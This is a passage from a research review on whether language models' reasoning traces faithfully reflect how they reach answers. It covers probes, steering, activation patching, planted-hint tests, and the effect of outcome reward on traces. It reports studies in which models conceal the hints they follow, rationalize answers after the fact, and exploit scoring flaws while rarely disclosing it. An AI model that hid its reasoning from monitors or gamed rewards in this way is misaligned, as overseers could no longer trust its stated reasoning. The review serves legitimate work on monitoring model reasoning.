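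Individual traces show both patterns. Asked about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe was more than 90 per cent confident from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched at about the point where R1 wrote that the two versions differ.

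### Text written after the answer forms

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only traces that had helped the model, so they left out questions it could answer correctly without a trace. They made the model answer after each sentence of the trace and defined the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that raised its confidence most. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. They report that its position depends more on the model than on the task's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of questions may explain part of this difference, because it removes many of the easy ones that a model can answer from the start.

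They also trained probes on the activations to detect whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. Stopping GPT-OSS-20B when the probe detected a final answer saved 39 per cent of the tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89 per cent of the model's full accuracy. A more cautious stopping rule saved 26 per cent of the tokens and kept 98 per cent of the accuracy.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces and forced an answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent when they altered numbers before it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent. Earlier text clearly matters more, but later text can still change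 an answer the model has already reached. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of answers, even though the model could still read the intact text before the boundary.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks with the logit lens, the method Brauer and colleagues applied to filler. After each reasoning step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 62 per cent of steps. Much of the disagreement came from steps written after the internal signal had stabilized, and replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

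Their signal tracks the correct answer, so it would not detect when a model had settled on a wrong one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead measures when the model's preference for its own final answer becomes stable, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Steering an answer that exists before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in a model's activations before the model had written anything. Their main experiments used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models had been trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a social act is acceptable, a statement about sport is plausible, or a conclusion follows from its premises.

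Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the researchers averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = average activation before "yes" − average activation before "no"

They scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed in the direction w. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often the answer changed when they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, or with a similar trace containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Each range covers the five models.

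| Task | AUC before the trace | Changed by removing the trace | Changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acts | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed a trace to reach it. But a misleading trace changed more than half of each model's answers, so these answers were still provisional.

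A weak probe can also miss an answer that the model can give. On logical deduction, the probe's AUC for the smaller Gemma model was only 0.69, but removing the trace changed just 2 per cent of the model's answers. The 2 per cent figure comes from 50 questions the model had answered correctly, so it may not hold for other questions.

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every position after the prompt, pushing the model towards "yes" or "no". For every model and task, this steering changed more answers than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no", rather than from changing an earlier decision.

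Steering often changed the reasoning too. In one case, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judged a statement about him plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, in which the model invents a false premise that supports the steered answer. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that claim implausible.

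Cox and colleagues argue that coherent confabulations show that steering changes the model's answer specifically, rather than causing a general breakdown. However, of the 200 randomly sampled steered traces they rechecked, 47 had originally been labeled as confabulations, 40 as having a conclusion that did not follow from the premises, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. The share of traces with both faults grew with the strength of the steering. Some steered answers do look like rationalizations, but in many traces the reasoning was incoherent.

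An appendix applies the same methods to one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe was weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was still above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect, even on anachronisms. This matches the "unused" reading, in which the probe finds information that does not determine the answer. Another possible explanation is that this way of steering does not work on reasoning models, and one model is too few to tell which is right.

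### Following a written step through the layers

A more direct test of whether the model uses its trace is to replace the activations at the trace's own positions. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took them from a run without a trace, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. As a control, they replaced activations at the same number of other positions. Their index, which they set to zero if it is negative or the effects are tiny, is

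index = (drop from trace positions − drop from other positions) / (sum of both drops)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes models depend more on the trace and that other models may bypass it.

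The evidence for this is thin. The StrategyQA test used only 20 questions, with reasoning supplied by the researchers rather than the model. On TruthfulQA, where the reported bypass was almost complete, the supposed trace consisted only of the words "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to bypass. The results also list identical figures for two unrelated models, Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like a copying error.

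Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that an index of zero does not necessarily mean bypass. Attention may carry a result from the trace to other positions in an early layer. Replacing the activations at the trace positions after that layer then has no effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, observed this pattern in Qwen3-4B, the model with an index of zero. They gave it made-up facts about invented names and had it look up two to six of them in a row, writing down each result. They then replaced the activations at one written result with those from a run in which that fact was different. They could predict the exact wrong answer because they knew where the altered fact would lead.

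In layer 8 of 36, the replacement produced the predicted answer in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for a replacement at a random position. The effect had disappeared by layer 20. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a similar decline along the sequence in a model that reasons in vectors. Swapping in an intermediate value from another problem at the start of the latent reasoning produced that problem's answer in 90 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.5 per cent at the fifth latent step. A null result at one layer or position is therefore weak evidence that the model never used the value.

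Editing the written name instead of its activations changed the answer as predicted in 88 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model depends on its steps. But replacing the activations in layer 8 may understate that dependence, because the first seven layers had already processed the original name and could have passed information about it to other positions.

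### When an edit changes the mechanism

The opposite problem arises when a model notices an edit and stops relying on the edited text. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) studies this in GPT-OSS-20B, using sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace adds the hundreds, tens and units in turn: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. If the researchers change 511 to 611 in the second sum, a model that uses the edited number should write 641 next.

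Averaged over the steps, the model wrote the number implied by the edit in 39 per cent of cases. Even when it just had to copy the total, it copied the altered total only about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had often determined the answer independently of the trace, but it could also have recalculated it from the unaltered numbers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise attributes the small effect of changing single steps to redundancy in the trace.

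The researchers then let the model continue after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73 per cent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3 per cent it carried the error through to the answer. In the other 23 per cent, it reached the right total without mentioning the error. For example, when an edit changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500 in a calculation of 252 + 175, the model subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct total, 427. Since 325 is exactly the amount needed to correct the sum, the model must have had some other way of getting the answer.

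To find out whether the edit itself had changed how the model worked, Kang and colleagues recorded how strongly each position attended to the others while the model solved 20 unedited problems. They then imposed those attention patterns on runs with an edited number in the second sum, so that the edit could not change where the model attended.

| Attention in the edited run | Model wrote the number implied by the edit |
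|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that fixing attention is not enough to make the model follow the edit. The model apparently reads the previous total when nothing is wrong, but attends elsewhere when the total seems wrong. Imposing the normal attention pattern prevents this, so the 73 per cent does not measure how much an unedited answer depends on the written total, since other routes would lead to the same number. The effect was also weaker at most other steps.

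When models detect errors this well, a low rate of error propagation may reflect their response to the edit as much as their normal use of the trace. The same problem affects experiments that replace the later text to test whether an answer is settled. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the replacement because it looked wrong, even though it would have relied on its own text.

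## Planted hints and unprompted rationalization

Editing a trace can make a model work differently from usual. Researchers can instead change only the prompt and let the model write its own trace. They plant a hint that points to a particular answer, then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

### Counting how often a trace reports a hint

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
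2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes a model's answer to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning for 50 of those 200, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version in 2025, as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of hint:

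- someone's opinion about the answer
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square next to the hinted option, after solved examples in which the square marked the correct one
- metadata that lists the answer
- the code of a grading function that accepts only one option
- a message saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it followed 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. For potentially harmful hints, such as those involving unauthorized access, the rates were 29 and 20 per cent. Both models acknowledged hints more often than the non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

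Claude's traces averaged 2,064 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes the extra length as a sign of effort to construct a misleading justification. But the traces also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions, and models may write more about those anyway.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning with an outcome reward would lead models to acknowledge hints more often in their traces. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA. When models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, they disclosed this in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward mentioning a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment on hinted arithmetic.

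Other stages of training also affect acknowledgement. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise?*, planted wrong answers in the metadata of 100 questions and tested four saved versions of OLMo-3. The pretrained version followed the hint in about a tenth of attempts. It rarely acknowledged the hint, mostly because it rambled or repeated the question. After fine-tuning on examples, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often and concealed it in 43 per cent of those cases. The next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other, raised concealment above 50 per cent. In some traces, the model now changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation led to the hinted answer. The last stage, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, made the model follow the hint slightly less often but hardly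 changed concealment. The study tested only one family of models and one kind of hint, so other training recipes may have different effects.

### Why acknowledgement rates vary between studies

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. They acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model that judged the traces may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

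Two ways of scoring the same traces gave very different results. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace depended on the hint to reach the answer. The other counted any trace containing certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
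| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for the answer counts as an acknowledgement under the second method, but may not under the first. Such traces probably account for much of the 43-point difference for that hint.

The rate also depends on which text researchers examine. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4 per cent, the words appeared in the trace but not in the final response. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent, and neither text contained them in 11.8 per cent. These figures are approximate because some of the search words, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

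Anthropic reported that newer Claude models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 study that used Redwood Research's automated research system, found that all 30 models it tested still followed hints. The models followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones but acknowledged them more often, by a median of 34 percentage points.

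Part of that gap arose by chance. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong the first time, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without the hint. The hint then had no influence, but the trace is still counted as omitting it. When the study excluded questions that the model could get right on a second attempt without the hint, the gap fell to 19 points.

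The researchers could not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, which followed incorrect hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and acknowledged them more often. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found far fewer acknowledgements in the same traces than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to the original. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but the researchers could see only summaries of those models' traces.

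### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. They filtered the questions so that a model could not correctly answer "yes" to both or "no" to both.

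Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. In one trace, it correctly reasoned that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. It also answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer was "yes". One of these traces included the argument that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

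The main test used 4,834 pairs and ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

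Suppose a model leans towards "no" on questions about film release dates. For one pair of films, it correctly answers "no" nine times out of ten. It also answers "no" to the reversed question eight times out of ten, although the correct answer is then "yes". Its accuracy is 90 per cent on the first question and 20 per cent on the second, so the pair counts.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
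| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models in use now. The lowest rate, which represents two pairs, comes from a version of Claude limited to 1,024 thinking tokens. With that limit, the model declined to answer at least once on 27.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 6.5 per cent when the limit was 64,000. With the higher limit, it sometimes invented reasons for its answers to questions it had declined under the lower one, and its unfaithfulness rate was slightly higher.

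Different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, without an answer being settled in advance. This could explain many of the pairs, since in about half of them the traces gave inconsistent facts but used the same kind of argument. In another 18 per cent, only the argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain. Both figures are medians across eight models. Probes also detected part of the bias towards "yes" or "no" in the activations before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues still call their evidence for rationalization preliminary. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the pairs remain ambiguous, which could account for some of the very low rates.

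The test misses post-hoc reasoning that leads to correct answers. A model that remembers both release dates will answer both questions correctly, even if it chooses each answer before writing any reasoning. The 0.04 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude reasoned post hoc.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found unjustified steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. Reasoning models took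 such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

### Hints to copy and hints to calculate

When a hint states the answer, a model can often follow it without writing any reasoning. For example, if the metadata lists C as the answer, attention can carry that letter from the prompt to the final response. Emmons and colleagues (2025) therefore compared such hints with ones that the model had to work out.

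Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gives an example of the second kind. Each letter stands for a number, starting with A = 0, and the correct answer is the letter for (X + D) mod 4. The model has to convert X and D to 23 and 3, add them to get 26, divide by 4 to get a remainder of 2, and convert that back to C.

Dhoot reports that Emmons and colleagues tested Gemini models on GPQA. The models chose the options suggested by simple hints much more often than they did without a hint, and they often didn't mention the hint. They chose the options suggested by calculated hints at close to the no-hint rate, and when they followed one of these hints, they wrote out the calculation.

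Dhoot repeated the comparison on 11 models from six families. Each model got 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly, so that picking the hinted option was less likely to be a guess. Every model followed simple hints without acknowledging them more often than the baseline, by 3 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B and by 38 in GPT-5.5. With calculated hints, the largest excess over the baseline was 5 points, in Qwen3-32B.

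These low figures could also mean that the models ignored the calculated hints, so they don't prove that models have to reveal a calculation they use. Nearly all the models could decode such hints with a trace when asked, so many of them probably noticed the hint and chose their own answer, or never tried to decode it.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, dealt with this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by using a prompt that made models rely on the clues. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were hard-to-guess whole numbers, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

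METR first measured how often each model could solve each of 131 clues without a trace. It classed a clue as requiring a trace if the model had at most a 1 per cent chance of solving it without one. It then used two definitions of faithfulness, a strict one that required the trace to mention the clue and a relaxed one that required only that the trace mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out.

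Traces often failed the strict definition, even with difficult clues. But in 21,272 attempts with clues that required a trace, METR found only three that might have failed the relaxed definition. METR illustrates the difference with an invented trace for the clue "7 + 8 * 2", in which the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace contains the whole calculation but gives a false account of where the numbers came from. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also found that models acknowledged hints in the form of equations much more often than hints that stated the answer.

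How hard a hint is for a person poorly predicts whether a model needs a trace to use it. Dhoot tested five kinds of calculated hint at three levels of difficulty and compared accuracy with and without a trace. Most models needed a trace for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Accuracy without a trace barely changed as the numbers grew from three digits to five. This may be because the hints required only the remainder on division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. For example, to find (381 × 350) mod 4, a model can multiply the remainders of 81 and 50, which are 1 and 2, to get 2.

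Models also wrote out calculations that they could have done silently. In every combination of model and hint type, including those where the model didn't need a trace, fewer than 30 per cent of the answers that followed the hint failed to mention it. A visible calculation therefore doesn't prove that the model needed to write it. Dhoot suggests that this openness may come from training and could disappear if training changed.

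### When a trace carries a hint's influence without mentioning it

A hint can also affect the answer by shaping what the model writes in the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which consideration to raise next, and that a hint can bias them. In an invented example, a professor's opinion leads a model to list three arguments for option B and only one for option D. The model then chooses B because of those arguments, though the trace omits the professor. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes locating such effects by having the model rewrite the rest of a trace from different points and seeing where the distribution of answers shifts.

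In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this idea on three small Llama and Gemma models, using a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares as hints. At least 80 per cent of the traces that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these traces with an ellipsis, leaving the hint in the prompt. If the model no longer gave the hinted answer, the hint alone had not been enough to produce it.

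The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many tests, and in 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. In a smaller set of tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the figure reached 72 per cent with black squares but was close to zero with metadata, except for Qwen on one set of questions. This fits the difference between copying and calculating, because metadata states the answer, whereas a model has to infer what the squares mean. But the hint had already changed all these answers once, so some were probably unstable and might have changed after any disturbance.

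To separate the two routes from hint to answer, Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading that prompt and trace. They calculated:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

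The original trace is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the hinted trace is the one it wrote when given the hint, without mentioning it. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the hint in the prompt nor the hinted trace, 0.35 with only the hint, and 0.40 with only the hinted trace. The direct effect is then 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every task. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. For Qwen3-32B with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, which means the hinted traces made the hinted answer less likely.

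The positive effects show that a trace can influence the answer without naming the hint. They do not establish Zaman and Srivastava's further conclusion that such traces are not purely post-hoc. A model might settle on B because of the hint and then write a persuasive argument for B. That argument could still raise the probability of B when pasted into a prompt without the hint. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that misleading traces changed answers that models could give without any reasoning.

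A third argument in the paper is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces per question and found that, when the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for Gemma. They take this as a sign that the traces that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each trace independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, that figure would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with 87 per cent of traces omitting the hint, and does not explain why they do. The model that judged whether traces mentioned hints was also unreliable, though the ellipsis results held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

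Mentioning a hint and depending on the trace can occur in any combination:

| | Trace mentions the hint | Trace does not mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the trace | The model says the prompt contains a formula, works it out and gets C | A professor's opinion biases the arguments, which lead the model to B |
| Answer does not depend on the trace | The model says the metadata lists B, but would also answer B without a trace | The model copies B from the metadata and writes an unrelated justification |

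Hint tests can tell the columns of this table apart, but telling the rows apart requires changing or removing the trace. At an acknowledgement rate of 25 per cent, a reader would miss the hint's influence in three out of four traces, but those traces could still have determined the answer.

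## How outcome reward shapes reasoning that is needed, used or ignored

If a reasoning trace determines the answer, it also determines whether the model earns its reward, even if the trace never mentions what influenced it. A short calculation shows how strongly training with an outcome reward acts on such a trace. The calculation is theoretical, and real training differs from it in several ways.

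### The gradient on a trace

An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where the model receives one score for the whole response, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define it. Let π(z) be the probability that the model writes the trace z for a given question, and Q(z) the probability that it then answers correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is the sum of π(z)Q(z) over all traces. Training moves the model's weights along the gradient of this sum, written ∇, which is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest:

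∇(expected reward) = E[Q(z) ∇log π(z)] + E[∇Q(z)]

E stands for the average over the traces the model writes. The *answer term*, E[∇Q(z)], changes how well the model answers after a given trace. The *trace term*, E[Q(z) ∇log π(z)], changes which traces it writes. In it, ∇log π(z) is the direction that makes the trace z more probable. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, these directions average to zero, and the trace term is a covariance:

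trace term = Cov(Q(z), ∇log π(z))

If Q(z) is the same for every trace, the covariance is zero and the reward does not favour any trace over another.

Suppose the model writes either trace A or trace B, each half the time, and a single number called a logit controls the choice. Raising the logit makes A more probable. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, the gradient on the logit is

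½ × 0.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.2

If the probability is 0.9 after either trace, the two parts cancel and the gradient is 0. In general, if the model writes A with probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in Q. The table applies this formula to invented cases.

| Case | Share of A | Correct after A | Correct after B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace needed, and only A works | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
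| Trace needed, but the model rarely writes one that works | 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Trace needed, and both A and B work | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trace used but not needed, and B sometimes misleads | 50% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Trace ignored | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Outcome reward does not necessarily shape a model's reasoning trace strongly, even when the model needs the trace to answer correctly. Training compares only the traces the model writes, so the reward has a strong effect only while some of them work and others fail. It teaches the model little when working traces are very rare, and nothing more once every trace works.

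### Noise, normalization, length and style

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few attempts, so chance can change the wording of reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the model attempts a question four times with each of two phrasings and has a 50% chance of success with either. If three attempts with the first phrasing happen to succeed and only one with the second, the estimated gradient is 0.125 in favour of the first, although the true gradient is 0. These errors cancel on average, but the wording can still drift over a long training run.

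Many recipes use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with others on the same question. It weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all attempts in a group of eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change. If seven succeed and one fails, each success gets a weight of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The update then makes the whole failed trace less probable, including sentences that had nothing to do with the failure.

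A length penalty makes the reward depend on the trace's length as well as the answer, which puts direct pressure on ignored text. If each token reduces the reward by 0.001, an ignored trace of 300 tokens gets 0.2 less than one of 100 tokens with the same accuracy, and the gradient in the example becomes 0.05 in favour of the shorter trace. Training can still favour a needed trace under the same penalty. If the working trace has 300 tokens and the failing one has 100, their rewards are 0.6 and 0, so the gradient favours the longer trace.

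Style can also change Q(z) without adding logical content. Ending a trace by restating the result in the format the scoring program requires may prevent a formatting mistake in the answer. Writing "Wait" may lead to a useful check on some questions. The reward then reinforces the habit, and the model may also write "Wait" on questions where it makes no difference.

The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so an update that improves the answer can change later traces as a side effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives some evidence of this. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints planted in them. As training went on, the traces that led to a hinted answer mentioned the hint less and less. No training problem contained a hint, so the reward could not have directly favoured hiding one.

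The researchers also tried a method called CoT Gradient, which lets only the computation at the trace's own positions change the weights. The model followed hints about as often and solved unhinted problems about as well, but its traces kept revealing the hints, and around 90 per cent of them contained the hinted value. This suggests that updates at the prompt and answer positions had been changing the traces, but doesn't prove it, because the restriction also changes how the model learns to write the trace itself.

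### Why ignored text stays close to what the model imitated

Reasoning that a model ignores stays close to the text the model learned to imitate, mainly because the reward gives the model no reason to change it. In He et al.'s experiments, even models that received random rewards depended on their traces, most likely because of earlier training.

The factor p(1 − p) limits how much training changes most tokens the model is already sure of, even in traces that matter. Many tokens in a sentence are nearly certain once the model has written the preceding words. For a choice the model makes 99 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. An experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) fits this. It applied reinforcement learning only to the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. The paper attributes most of the gain in reasoning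 to those tokens and found that training on the rest contributed little and may have done harm in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

A token can be uncertain without affecting the answer. A model may be equally unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore", and the answer will be the same with either. Outcome reward could change the text where the model is uncertain, but it favors one token over another only if the choice affects the answer.

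Some recipes also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. They subtract β times a measure of the distance between the current and original distributions, called the KL divergence. If the way the model answers after each trace is held fixed, the best distribution of traces is

π(z) proportional to π₀(z) × e^(Q(z)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes one decorative phrasing three times as often as another. If Q is the same for both, the ratio stays at three to one after training. If Q is 0.9 for one trace and 0.1 for the other, and β is 0.2, the ratio between them changes by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The penalty therefore pulls drifting decorative text back to where it started but gives way where a trace affects the reward.

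In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* used a coefficient of 0.001 for ordinary mathematics and no penalty for its other two tasks. Without a penalty, noise and changes to the shared weights can cause ignored text to drift.

### Imitating reasoning written from a known answer

The text a model imitates may itself be post-hoc. Developers often have questions with reliable answers but no worked solutions, so they show a model the answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. A second model, the student, then learns from these traces, but has to reason without the answer when people use it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how far the visible answer shapes such traces in three ways:

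- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace, leaving out words already in the question.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the trace. If the average uncertainty is 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.9 bits with it, the score is 0.3.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer is to predict from the question and the trace than from the question alone.

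Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring, and students trained on the resulting traces performed worse. Peng and colleagues argue that a model has to keep taking an answer into account to avoid it, so the answer influences more of what it writes. Results were better when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, retrieval and inference, and then filled it in. A version of this method that used fine-tuning to teach the model the format scored up to 10 points higher than the instruction to conceal the answer.

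A sound derivation also makes the answer easier to predict, and knowing the answer can help a writer choose the right next step, so high anchoring doesn't prove that a derivation is unsound. But these traces show how a student can learn to write fluent, confident justifications before any outcome reward is applied. If the student's answers don't depend on these justifications, the reward does not directly discourage them.

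### Causal importance during training

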